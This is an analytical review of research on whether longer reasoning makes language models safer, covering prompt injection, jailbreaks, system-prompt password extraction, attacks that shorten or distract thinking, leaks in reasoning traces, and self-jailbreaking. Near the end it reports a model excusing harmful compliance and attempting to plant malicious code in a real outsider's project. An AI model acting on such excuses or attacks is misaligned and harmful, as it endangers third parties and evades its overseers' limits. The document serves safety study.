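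An attempt therefore worked about 9% of the time at the lowest level and 4% at the highest. Each average rests on only 20 successes, and if attempts succeed independently, its standard error is more than a fifth of its value. The difference between the lowest and highest levels is probably real, but there is too little data to tell much about how the success rate changes between them, and the three middle levels are indistinguishable.

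The transfer figures have a subtler problem, because each level was tested on a different set of 80 prompts. The lowest level's set included the 20 prompts that had beaten the highest level, while the highest level's set included the 20 that had beaten the lowest. If prompts that beat a long-thinking model are stronger in general, the difference in prompts explains some of the fall from 36% to 19%.

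It is still good evidence, since the testers adapted to the model and didn't know which setting they were testing. But the effect is much smaller than in the arithmetic tasks. The testers found their 20 prompts at every level of thinking, and the longest thinking roughly doubled the work this took.

### Four conditions for a safe answer

Zaremba and colleagues explain what thinking can and can't contribute by listing four things that a model needs in order to respond safely under attack:

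1. It can separate its input into parts, so that it can tell instructions from data and higher-ranking instructions from lower ones.
2. Rules exist that say what it should allow and how it should resolve conflicts.
3. It knows those rules, because they are in the prompt or because it learned them in training.
4. It can apply the rules to the case in front of it, including cases unlike any in its training.

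Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise an email that contains an instruction to forward the user's inbox to a stranger. The assistant has to identify that the instruction came from the email, not the user. Its developer must have decided how it should handle instructions found in emails, and the assistant has to know that decision. It also has to recognise this text as such an instruction, even if the attacker has disguised it as a routine delivery notice.

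Extra thinking helps with that last step. The model can restate the odd line in plain words, compare it with the rule and notice the conflict, much as o1 did when it decoded a request written in cipher. But thinking can't supply a rule that the developer never wrote, and a model that looks for one may make one up, as o1 sometimes did. If nothing in the format shows where the user's words end, the model has to guess, and a clever attacker can influence the guess.

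The arithmetic task tests only whether the model applies the rule. Tags separate the untrusted text, and the prompt states an unambiguous rule. Zaremba and colleagues compare a safety specification to the law and the model to a judge, and say they wanted to test the judges without also having to fix the law. This makes the experiment clean, but the most impressive results come from this setting, where the design guarantees the other three conditions. The researchers say they have no complete solution even for applying the rules.

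Knowing a rule and applying it may be less distinct than they appear in the list. A model trained with deliberative alignment must recall its rules as it reasons, and a longer trace might help it do so. The experiments that put the rules in the prompt don't test this.

### Is this just capability?

In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues warned against "safetywashing", or presenting a general improvement in capability as progress on safety. The warning is relevant here because longer thinking makes these models better at almost everything.

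Zaremba and colleagues concede that this critique could apply to their work, but they give two reasons to doubt it. They don't believe their tests inherently track capability, and Ren and colleagues themselves found that scores on similar tests got worse as models became more capable. If capability gained through thinking makes models more resistant to jailbreaks, but capability gained through training doesn't, then thinking must contribute something that scale alone did not.

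This reply is fairly convincing for StrongREJECT, where a more capable model could just as well have given a more useful harmful answer. It is weaker for the arithmetic task, where resisting the attacker and answering correctly are nearly the same thing, so "better at following instructions in a confusing prompt" describes the result about as well as "safer" does. Under either description, someone whose agent reads untrusted web pages will want it to have this ability.

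Proponents also point to the practical advantage that a developer trains a model once but can adjust how long it thinks on each request, and so can allow more thinking when the stakes are high.

### Where more thinking fails to protect

The same experiments turned up three exceptions.

Attack success sometimes rises before it falls as a model thinks longer. The clearest example was an attack that asked for the correct answer multiplied by seven. With very little thinking, the model couldn't carry out the attacker's instructions, so the attack failed. With a bit more, it could solve the problem and do the extra multiplication, so the attack succeeded more often. The model reliably recognized that it should have ignored the request only when it thought for longer still. A small increase in thinking could therefore make a model less safe if it becomes able to follow a malicious instruction before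 it can reliably reject one.

Attackers can also try to make a model think less. Human testers found a prompt that did this, and it worked well on o1-mini and less well on o1-preview. If models are more vulnerable when they think less, a defence that relies on long thinking has to stop attackers from controlling its length. Zaremba and colleagues note that a monitor can at least detect unusually short reasoning. They also checked whether their other attacks had worked by reducing the model's thinking. Those attacks mostly hadn't, since the amount of thinking stayed about the same under attack and in some cases grew.

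The opposite failure, in which the model thinks for unusually long, is more surprising. For each requested level of thinking, Zaremba and colleagues compared the 5% of cases where the model actually thought the longest with the median case. Attacks succeeded more often on average in the longest cases at every level but the lowest. They call this "nerd sniping", after the joke about distracting a clever person with an irresistible puzzle, and suggest that the model gets stuck in unproductive loops. Their automated attacker sometimes found this method by itself, keeping the model busy with something other than the policy.

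Raising the requested level of thinking therefore lowers attack success on average, but within each level, attacks succeed most often in the longest traces. These findings are compatible because a hard case or an attack that is already working may make a trace longer than others at the same level, so a long trace doesn't show that the model has been careful.

### Twelve open models

OpenAI didn't say exactly how it had lengthened the models' thinking, and outsiders couldn't inspect o1's traces. In July 2025, Wu and colleagues tested the same idea on 12 open-weight models from the DeepSeek R1, Qwen and Phi families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They used budget forcing to vary the length of the thinking from 100 to 16,000 tokens.

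The prompt injection test used 500 prompts with an unrelated instruction inserted into the data. In one, the task is to explain a statute, and the text of the statute ends with a question about what books are made of. The model is instructed to follow only the main task. QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model, ignored the inserted instruction about 35% of the time with 100 tokens of thinking and about 75% of the time with 16,000.

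They also tested whether users could extract a secret password from a model's system prompt, which Zaremba and colleagues hadn't tried. QwQ-32B kept the password secret about 60% of the time with the shortest reasoning budget and 80% with the longest.

On 450 plainly harmful requests, thinking made almost no difference. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every budget. Wu and colleagues suggest that harmful requests are inherently ambiguous, so further reasoning doesn't settle them. The lack of explicit rules may matter as much. The researchers wrote defensive rules into the prompts for the injection and extraction tests, but sent the harmful requests without any, relying on whatever the models had learned in training. A model with only a vague idea of its rules gains little from applying them at greater length, so the four conditions would predict a flat refusal rate under either explanation.

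The low end of these curves may be unreliable, because a limit of 100 tokens may cut the model off before it has finished restating the question. Some of QwQ-32B's gain may come from no longer being cut off this way. Even so, the improvement from longer thinking is not limited to OpenAI's models.

### When the attacker can read the trace

All these results are based only on the final answer. When Wu and colleagues assumed the attacker could also see the reasoning, the trend reversed. R1-Qwen-14B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's reasoning, produced reasoning free of the attacker's material about 90% of the time with 100 tokens of thinking, but less than 20% of the time with 16,000.

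They give a simple argument for expecting this. Some tokens would give an attacker what he wants, such as part of a password. Suppose that at every point in the trace, whatever the model has written so far, the next token has at least a probability p of being one of them. Then each token is harmless with probability at most 1 − p. A trace of L tokens is harmless only if every token in it is, which has a probability of at most (1 − p) multiplied by itself L times. The chance of at least one harmful token is therefore

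Pr(leak within L tokens) ≥ 1 − (1 − p)^L

If p = 0.0001, or one token in ten thousand, the bound is about 1% at 100 tokens. It rises to 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10%, at 1,000 tokens and to about 80% at 16,000 tokens.

The argument doesn't need the tokens to be independent, because p is a minimum that holds whatever came before. But the existence of such a minimum is a strong assumption. A model that has already decided to refuse and is drafting a polite reply may have almost no chance of leaking anything. Suppose the risk is 1% at the first token and halves with each one after that. The risks add up to no more than 2%, so the chance of a leak never exceeds that, however long the model thinks. Without the assumption, the argument shows only that extending a trace can't remove a leak already in it.

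R1-Qwen-14B's figures don't fit a constant risk per token. A 10% failure rate at 100 tokens implies a risk of about one in a thousand for each token. At that rate, practically no trace of 16,000 tokens would be free of harmful tokens, yet somewhat under a fifth were. Either the risk per token falls as the trace gets longer, or some prompts are much safer than others. The bound correctly implies that longer traces fail more often, but projecting the risk per token from short traces onto long ones would badly overstate the danger.

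Wu and colleagues acknowledge that whether a leak in the trace matters depends on what the attacker wants. In a prompt injection, he usually wants the model to do something, so he gains nothing if the model mentions the planted instruction in its trace and then ignores it. The fall in robustness from 90% to below 20% comes from the injection test, so it is the least worrying of their results in practice. An attacker who wants to steal a password only has to read it in the trace, and in that test R1-Qwen-14B's robustness fell by roughly 60%. For harmful requests, the models' robustness fell by 20% to 40%, and there too the trace may contain the forbidden instructions even if the answer is a refusal.

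When Wu and colleagues wrote, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commonly hid raw reasoning traces from users. So the exposure probably matters most to a business that puts secrets in an open-weight model's prompt and shows customers the trace.

Hiding the trace doesn't remove every risk. Some models call outside tools while they are still thinking, so a bad decision can have consequences even if the model later reverses it. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling open models that they could make such calls in their reasoning. Phi-4-reasoning, a Microsoft model, avoided unsafe calls every time with 100 tokens of thinking and about 87% of the time with 8,000. The models had no real tools, so the experiment demonstrates the problem more than it measures it. Determined attackers can also extract hidden reasoning. In a public competition, participants got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal theirs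 at least ten times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

### When the attack damages what the model sees

Longer thinking also gave limited protection against image attacks in OpenAI's results. Zaremba and colleagues tested a version of o1 with vision on photographs that other researchers had altered, almost invisibly, to make image models misidentify them. The attacks succeeded 46% of the time, and still 39% of the time with the most thinking reported.

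*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. Reasoning can only work with what the model has taken in, and these attacks corrupt that before reasoning begins. In one demonstration, an undefended vision model described an altered photograph of a water bird, the American coot, as an abstract picture of a person swimming. Asked to name the subject from that description, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered "seashore" both with little thinking and with a budget of 16,000 thinking tokens. A well-defended vision model described the same photograph as a black bird, possibly a duck. From that description, Claude guessed wrongly with little thinking but correctly with a lot.

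They hypothesize that thinking improves robustness more the more closely the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. They abbreviate the hypothesis to RICH because it predicts that models which are already robust will gain the most. It adds to the four conditions the requirement that a model perceive an attacked input well enough for a rule to have any bearing on it.

The main tests compared three related vision models with no, light and heavy adversarial training. The attacker knew each model's internals and adjusted the image's pixels step by step until the model gave a chosen wrong answer. The prompt included text contradicting that answer and an instruction to trust the text. McDonald and colleagues increased compute by repeating the text up to five times. When large pixel changes were allowed, the heavily trained model withstood the attack for an average of 25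 steps without the defensive text and 63 with five repetitions. The model without adversarial training went from about 6 steps to 7. Repeating text is a crude substitute for thinking, though, because the model doesn't reason between repetitions.

McDonald and colleagues came closer to the original question by asking the models to identify the altered photographs with and without a chain of thought. Reasoning raised accuracy from 62% to 73% for the heavily trained model, from 56% to 65.5% for the lightly trained one and from 38% to 44.5% for the untrained one. They found only the two trained models' gains statistically significant. This supports their case less than it seems to, because with 200 photographs, gains of 11, 9.5 and 6.5 points aren't clearly different from one another, even if the last one narrowly misses a threshold. The results from larger models support their case better. Llama-3.2-Vision-90B,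 which had no such training, gained half a point.

The best evidence comes from comparing one model before and after adversarial training. InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B is an open-weight reasoning model with vision. Forcing it to think for thousands of tokens per image did little to make it more robust to the altered photographs. After McDonald and colleagues gave its vision component light adversarial training, the same extra thinking made the model significantly more robust. The reasoning component came from the same starting point in both cases, so the change in what the model perceives is the natural explanation for the difference.

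The paper appeared in 2026 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. In the published abstract, McDonald and colleagues advise developers to combine defences in training with thinking at run time. This loses some of the original idea's appeal, because adversarial training again requires developers to choose in advance which attacks to prepare for. The combination also lowers scores on ordinary inputs. On unaltered photographs, with reasoning, the model without adversarial training scored 82% and the heavily trained one 72.5%. McDonald and colleagues therefore recommend the combination mainly for models with security uses.

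### Results on current models

Tests from 2026 give the idea only patchy support. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) reports that turning thinking on made Alibaba's Qwen-Flash easier to hijack in nearly every scenario, apparently because the model got better at carrying out planted instructions but not at spotting them. This resembles the early rise in attack success that Zaremba and colleagues saw, when the model had become capable enough to do what the attacker wanted but had not become more careful.

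The most extensive figures come from Anthropic, which tested prompt injection with thinking on and off for its July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5. The attackers had refined their methods against earlier models or the test scenarios themselves. They had between 10 and 200 attempts per scenario in the coding and browsing tests. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded without additional safeguards.

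| Setting | Model | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.41% |
| Coding | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 17.44% |
| Coding | Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.29% |
| Operating a computer | Opus 5 | 0.54% | 0.39% |
| Operating a computer | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 6.21% |
| Operating a computer | Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 6.04% |
| Web browsing | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 4.30% |
| Web browsing | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 17.8% |
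| Web browsing | Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 1.01% |

Attacks succeeded less often with thinking in four of the nine comparisons and more often in five. Most of the differences are too small to mean anything, but three are larger. Thinking more than halved the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 in coding but nearly doubled it in web browsing. Thinking also more than halved the rate against Sonnet 5 in computer use, though that test had only 14 scenarios.

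These comparisons turn thinking on or off, so they can't rule out a benefit from thinking much longer. Unlike in the arithmetic task, no tags mark the text to ignore, so the agent has to work out which parts of a web page it needs and which it should distrust before it can apply any rule. That might be why thinking is less dependable here, though Anthropic doesn't test this explanation.

Other changes made a larger and more consistent difference than thinking did. With thinking on, the attack success rate in web browsing fell from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.70% for Opus 5. When Anthropic turned on its strongest outside safeguards, which screen what the agent reads and block dangerous actions, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in the 129 browsing scenarios, with or without thinking.

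## The case that reasoning talks models into harmful compliance

Reasoning gives a model a chance to find reasons for going ahead with a harmful request, as well as a chance to notice that something is wrong. A model might learn to reason on mathematics and code, where every training problem has an answer. When one approach fails, the model does well to reread the question and try another interpretation, and stopping is never the right response. If the same model is then asked for help with stealing credit card numbers, refusing resembles leaving a problem unsolved. The model may apply the same habits and search for a reading of the request that it can answer, such as "perhaps the user is testing the shop's security".

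A model's answer depends on its reasoning trace as well as the prompt, so an innocent explanation that the model invents for a request can influence the answer much as if the user had supplied it.

### Excuses that no user offered

The main evidence comes from Yong and Bach's October 2025 study of self-jailbreaking. Reasoning models from the Qwen, Llama and Phi-4 families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, complied with 60% to 95% of the study's StrongREJECT prompts, while their base models complied with under 5%. The reasoning models' developers had given them benign reasoning training, which uses harmless problems and no safety examples.

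Yong and Bach had GPT-5 mark the sentences in each trace where the model reasoned its way past its own safety rules. To check GPT-5's labels, they labelled 250 traces by hand, about 8,300 sentences. GPT-5 was right about 94% of the time when it flagged a trace, and it found 93% of the traces it should have flagged. Depending on the model, between 20% and 60% of the successful harmful requests had at least one sentence in the trace where the model reasoned past its safety rules.

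Typically, the model excuses compliance by assuming that the user means well (a security professional, a student, a researcher) or that the question is hypothetical or for a story. In other traces, it dwells on possible benefits of complying or speculates about legal exceptions. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the model had also correctly reasoned that the request was harmful or illegal. When Yong and Bach asked the models outright whether the prompts were safe, the models classified 95% to 99% of them as unsafe.

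Yong and Bach conclude that the models could still recognize harm, although fine-tuning on unrelated material can remove that ability. The traces support their conclusion better than the classification test does. Every StrongREJECT prompt is harmful, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100% on the test.

It is less clear where the habit comes from. s1.1 learned to reason from only 1,000 worked examples, and Yong and Bach found none of the usual phrases ("maybe the user", "hypothetical", "fiction") in them, so the model wasn't copying excuses. Two models trained only by reinforcement learning also made excuses, but s1.1 learned by imitation, without any reward for solving problems, so reward can't be the whole explanation. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) even presents reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers as a way to improve reasoning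 without weakening safety.

*When Models Outthink Their Safety* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) independently reports the same pattern. The researchers gave models 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreaks, and checked whether the early part of each trace identified a risk. In nearly 80% of the unsafe cases they analysed, the reasoning identified the harm and then overrode that judgment. For DeepSeek-R1 the share was 93.7%.

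These shares are much higher than Yong and Bach's, partly because Mao and colleagues define the failure more broadly. In 57% to 59% of their cases, the model decided that adding a warning would be enough and then answered. It reinterpreted the request as innocent in only 37% to 41%. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark that labels harmful behaviour within reasoning traces, also separates these: a model that adds a warning still treats the content as harmful, whereas one that reinterprets the request no longer does. Only the second has really talked itself into anything. The prompts were also jailbreaks, so the user had often supplied the misleading framing, and "self-jailbreaking" is a slightly generous name for what followed. (Yong and Bach cite several studies in which attackers deliberately exploited models' long reasoning, even after safety training.)

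Self-jailbreaking also leaves much of the increase in compliance unexplained. Suppose a reasoning model complies with 80% of harmful prompts, and 40% of those cases contain an excuse. If removing every excuse turned each of those cases into a refusal, the model would still comply with 48% of the prompts, about ten times the rate of its base model. Yong and Bach acknowledge that other mechanisms may contribute. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) proposes one, in which certain attention heads (components that carry information from earlier parts of the text to later ones) weaken the model's internal signal for refusal.

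### What an excuse changes inside the model

A model that writes an excuse and then complies might have complied anyway. To find out whether the excuse had any effect, Yong and Bach looked at the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes each token.

They worked mainly with s1.1-7B, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. First they needed to know what compliance looks like in the activations. They gave its base model 100 safety-related questions under paired instructions, one encouraging it to help and the other to refuse. The difference between the average activations in the two cases gives a direction, v, that goes with complying. They found a direction for perceived harm in the same way, with instructions that pushed the model to call a prompt safe or unsafe. For activations h at layer l, the score on either direction is

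score = ⟨hₗ, vₗ⟩ / ‖V‖

The numerator is the dot product, which grows as the activations extend further along the direction. The denominator is the length of the vector formed by joining the directions from all layers, which puts the layers on a common scale.

Yong and Bach then followed both scores through s1.1-7B's reasoning about a request for help with a website promoting white supremacy. The trace began with doubts about law and ethics, followed by suggestions that the user might be curious, writing a story, or researching extremism for a project. Around these suggestions, the model's compliance score rose and its perceived harm score fell.

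This is still a correlation, so they ran an experiment on 102 hand-labelled cases. Whenever the model wrote a self-jailbreaking sentence, they had it rewrite that sentence until GPT-5 no longer classed it as an excuse, keeping everything before it the same. They then compared how much the original and rewritten sentences changed the two scores.

| Sentence | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harm |
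|---|---|---|
| Original excuse | +3.1 ± 0.8 | −2.9 ± 0.4 |
| Rewritten without an excuse | −0.2 ± 0.7 | +0.1 ± 0.5 |

This is much better evidence than the text of a reasoning trace. The prompt, the weights and the earlier reasoning are identical in both rows, so the difference must come from the excuse, which moves the model's internal state toward harmful compliance.

The experiment measures that internal state, though, not the final answer. Some of the shift may also reflect only the sentence's meaning, since text about an innocent student would probably lower perceived harm whether or not the model went on to help. Yong and Bach partly address this by steering the model, adding a multiple of a direction to its activations as it writes. Without steering, s1.1-7B followed its excuse with an outline of how to carry out the request about 90% of the time. When they pushed its activations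 back towards perceived harm just after the excuse, it refused more often, and stronger pushes produced more refusals. So perceived harm does affect the decision. A more direct test of the excuse would have been to let the model finish its answer from both versions of the sentence and count the refusals.

A reasoning trace can also make a refusal harder to reverse. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, used steering to push a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning from refusal towards compliance. Steering reversed 39% of refusals with the original trace in place and 70% with the trace removed. When the model wrote a new trace under steering, 94% of refusals reversed, and the new trace kept 48% of that effect after the steering stopped. On this evidence, the trace reinforces whichever decision the model already tends towards, and an excuse matters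 most when the model is already likely to comply.

### Switching the thinking off

These experiments don't show how much of the jump in compliance comes from thinking and how much from retraining. The natural test is to run the retrained model with thinking turned off.

*SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) did this with the smaller R1 models, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on R1's reasoning. It tested four conditions: an empty thinking block, a single sentence saying the model can answer without much thought, the model's usual thinking, and thinking extended by budget forcing until the model had continued ten times or reached 10,000 tokens. The table gives the share of safe responses to StrongREJECT's harmful requests.

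| Model | No thinking | One sentence | Usual thinking | Forced longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B | 95.2% | 71.2% | 19.2% | 31.0% |
| R1-7B | 99.7% | 94.2% | 36.4% | 42.2% |
| R1-8B | 99.7% | 98.1% | 46.6% | 61.3% |
| R1-32B | 99.7% | 99.7% | 50.5% | 76.4% |
| R1-70B | 99.7% | 99.7% | 55.3% | 86.9% |

On 250 prompts from WildJailbreak, models of this family gave safe responses 49% to 67% of the time with their usual thinking and 89% to 99% of the time without it. Retraining can't explain the gap, because each model was compared with itself. Yong and Bach interpret the result as support for their view, since a model that produces no reasoning can't use it to justify complying.

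This measurement somewhat overstates the effect, because Jiang and colleagues used an automatic classifier, Llama Guard, to judge the trace and the answer together, and an empty trace can't contain anything unsafe. When they judged the two separately, 58.9% of the R1 models' StrongREJECT responses had an unsafe trace, an unsafe answer or both, but only 36.5% had an unsafe answer. Even the 36.5% rate is far higher than the failure rates without thinking.

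They also ran these conditions only on harmful prompts, so the models may have become more cautious with all prompts. R1-1.5B was built by DeepSeek from a small mathematics model, so it would be surprising if it could tell harmful requests from harmless ones this well. Some of its "safe" responses may have been useless.

In the last column, every model was safer when forced to keep thinking than with its usual thinking. If thinking did harm by giving a model room for excuses, forcing more of it should have made them less safe. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a longer trace gives the model a chance to reflect on what it has written. The gains were smaller on WildJailbreak, between 2 and 12 points.

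This also matters for Yong and Bach's figures, because they fixed the thinking at 500 tokens. That may be long enough for a model to find an excuse to comply, but too short for it to then reconsider. We can't tell from their results what the same models would do with 5,000 tokens.

*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, January 2026) provides a cleaner comparison because it tests open models that developers had trained to work both with and without thinking. Turning thinking off therefore uses a normal mode instead of an improvised empty block. The paper also reports unsafe traces and unsafe answers separately. The attack success rates below are for SorryBench, another set of harmful requests.

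| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on, answer only | Thinking on, trace or answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.8% | 11.5% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.0% | 13.3% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.5% | 9.3% | 15.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 14.9% | 9.1% | 12.3% |
| Average | 9.3% | 10.8% | 16.3% |

Thinking raises the average failure rate by 7 points if unsafe traces count as failures, and by 1.5 points if only the answers count. The three Qwen models still gave more harmful answers with thinking on, and for Qwen3-32B the rate nearly doubled, but GLM-4.5-Air gave fewer. Both average increases are much smaller than the one in the R1 models, which went from almost no failures to failing about half the time.

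Li and colleagues also found that models fine-tuned on R1's reasoning were generally less safe, whether thinking was on or off. That fits poorly with Jiang and colleagues' near-perfect scores for the empty block, but it agrees with Yong and Bach's finding that retraining alone makes a model more compliant. Probably both effects are real, and their sizes depend on the model and on how researchers switch the thinking off. The three safest of the 32 open models that Li and colleagues ranked were all reasoning models, so the R1 family's safety problems aren't inevitable in reasoning models.

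### DeepSeek-R1 and its relatives

*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, by Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), is the most detailed early assessment of a single reasoning model. It compares two pairs of models. The first pair is Meta's Llama 3.3 and R1-70B, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Llama 3.3 on R1's reasoning. The second is V3 and R1, which DeepSeek trained from the same base model. The paper uses OpenAI's o3-mini, also a reasoning model, as an outside reference. The table shows the share of unsafe responses, or of successful attacks.

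| Test | Llama 3.3 | R1-70B | V3 | R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that break laws or company policies | 47.1% | 54.0% | 61.2% | 48.4% | 29.9% |
| Help with cyberattacks | 72.9% | 77.7% | 85.4% | 92.6% | 19.1% |
| Misuse of a code interpreter | 29.6% | 56.8% | 17.8% | 50.4% | 4.6% |
| Targeted phishing | 96.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5.0% |
| Jailbreaks | 82.1% | 74.6% | 84.6% | 73.9% | 56.6% |
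| Prompt injection | 25.1% | 39.0% | 34.3% | 40.2% | 15.5% |

Reasoning training made Llama less safe on five of the six tests. R1 was less safe than V3 on three and safer on two, and both models failed every time on phishing. In both pairs, the reasoning model resisted jailbreaks somewhat better, and Zhou and colleagues describe cases in which it spotted the danger while thinking. These comparisons don't separate the effect of thinking from the effect of training. o3-mini's results suggest that a model can reason and still refuse most of these requests, although OpenAI hasn't fully disclosed the model's safeguards.

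Zhou and colleagues observed that R1 and R1-70B usually refused when their reasoning traces addressed safety and concluded that the request was unacceptable. The models answered when the traces didn't address safety or concluded that the request was fine. The judgment sometimes came late, as in one trace where R1 listed ways to break into an organisation's network, then noted that this was illegal and refused. A 500-token limit could cut off this kind of recovery.

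Zhou and colleagues found that when reasoning models did comply with harmful requests, their answers tended to be more useful to the attacker. On questions where both models of a pair had given unsafe responses, two scoring models generally rated the reasoning model's response as more helpful. In the phishing test, R1 averaged 2.89 out of 5 for skill at manipulation, compared with 2.17 for V3. Two models with the same attack success rate can therefore pose different risks.

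### Results on 2026 models

Most models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and many had no safety training for their reasoning. Yong and Bach found that adding as few as 50 safety examples to the training largely restored refusals, so newer models may no longer have the problem.

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison. It tested eight models, including GPT-5.6-terra, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 576 requests for help gaining power or taking it from someone, plus 192 requests that models tend to refuse for other reasons. With thinking on, the odds of refusal fell to 0.31 times their level without thinking at the first effort setting, and to 0.21 times at the second. A model that refused 20% of requests without thinking would refuse about 5% at the second setting.

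This result supports the argument less strongly than it appears to, because the models differed enormously. On requests to take power from others, Grok 4.3's refusals fell by 41 percentage points at the second setting, while those of GPT-5.6-terra and two other models changed by one point at most. The 95% interval for the 0.21 runs from 0.08 to 0.54. Many of the requests are also legitimate or at least debatable, such as those from someone who wants a promotion that would displace their boss. A model that decides to help after reasoning may be correcting an over-refusal, so the drop in refusals only partly reflects a change in safety.

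Results for agents also vary. *Risky-Bench* (2026) compared thinking and non-thinking versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2 in simulated everyday services. Thinking made all four more vulnerable to attacks through the codebase or tool output. For attacks through the user's instructions or the agent's memory, the effect depended on the model.

The closest match to the original argument is an incident from July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity exercise when the model tried to slip malicious code into a software project belonging to a real person who had nothing to do with the test. Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was targeting as "personas".

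*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. Agents on long tasks rely on a written summary of their earlier work, so the researchers edited that summary to include evidence that the project's maintainer was real and unconnected to the exercise. With about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not acknowledged, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With sixteen, it still attacked in every run. When the summary also included a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs.

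When Mythos 5 argued that the maintainer was simulated, its reasons were often bad. For example, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, all of which supported the conclusion that let the model continue the task. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. It also became more likely to describe the maintainer as simulated as it got further into the task.

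The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect it comes from training that favours completing tasks, though they describe their evidence for this as relatively indirect. In a wider set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for GPT-6 Astra, 1% for Opus 5 and zero for Opus 5.5. These figures may not reflect how the models would behave in real use, because Astra usually stated that its tool results were fabricated and the newer Anthropic models more often suspected an alignment test.

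Mythos 5's excuses closely resemble those of the small open models, but it is doubtful that they caused the attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues didn't vary how much the model reasoned. Changing the model's statements about the maintainer barely changed its actions, which is hard to explain if its belief about the maintainer caused the attacks. Across the models that attacked, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems, so the other attacks apparently didn't depend on an excuse.

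## The case that visible thinking rarely changes the decision

Mythos 5's excuses probably didn't cause its attacks, and Ri and colleagues at Princeton make a similar argument about refusals. They argue that a model's inclination to refuse or comply is largely in place by the time it has read the prompt, and that the trace mostly elaborates on it. If they are right, thinking has little effect on how safely models behave, for better or worse.

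A June 2026 study tested four open-weight models on 2,500 harmful prompts, most of them jailbreaks, and 2,885 harmless prompts of kinds that models tend to refuse. The last column below shows the difference between each model's refusal rates on the two sets.

| Model | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused | Gap in refusal rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% | 6.0% | 7.1 points |
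| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% | 21.2% | 8.2 points |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% | 38.5% | 14.2 points |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% | 44.9% | 28.6 points |

With thinking on, Qwen3-8B answered nearly everything and GPT-OSS-20B refused many requests of both kinds. No model was good at telling the two kinds apart, so deliberation had plenty of room to help.

### Predicting the answer from the first thinking token

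A linear probe tests whether a model's activations contain a particular piece of information. Researchers record the activations for many examples, label each with its outcome, and fit a weighted sum that separates the outcomes:

probability of refusal = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at one token, w holds a learned weight for each activation, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The researchers then test the probe on examples it wasn't fitted to. A probe this simple can succeed only if the information is easy to read from the activations, but its success doesn't show that the model uses it.

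Ri and colleagues took h from the last layer of each model at the first token of the thinking trace, and used the final answer as the label. They scored the probe by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random prompt the model went on to refuse than to a random prompt it went on to answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

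Ri and colleagues report values from 0.84 to 0.95. The values were 0.90 to 0.97 when harmful and harmless prompts were pooled, but pooling makes the task easier because a probe can do well just by telling the two kinds of prompt apart. A second probe, given only the first word the model wrote, did little better than chance, so the signal in the activations did not come from a telltale opening word.

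When the probe had to predict either refusal or compliance, its accuracy was 76% to 88%, with the two outcomes weighted equally. That is impressive for a prediction made before any visible reasoning, but it is still wrong 12% to 24% of the time.

The signal was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply over its last few tokens. It then fell and rose again over the trace, with the activations for eventual refusals and eventual compliance far apart at the first token, closer together in the middle, and far apart again at the end. Five more models showed the same pattern, including the larger Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek's R1-8B.

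### Fixing the start of a trace

The continuation test asks how much is still undecided once a model has begun to think. Ri and colleagues sampled eight traces for each prompt, cut each one after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of its length, and sampled eight answers from each cut-off trace. If q is the share of those eight answers that refuse, the remaining variation is

4q(1 − q)

Four refusals out of eight give q = 0.5 and a variation of 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1, the maximum. One refusal out of eight gives 4 × 1/8 × 7/8, or about 0.44. Eight matching answers give 0. If a fair coin decided each answer, the average would be 0.875 rather than 1, because eight flips often split unevenly.

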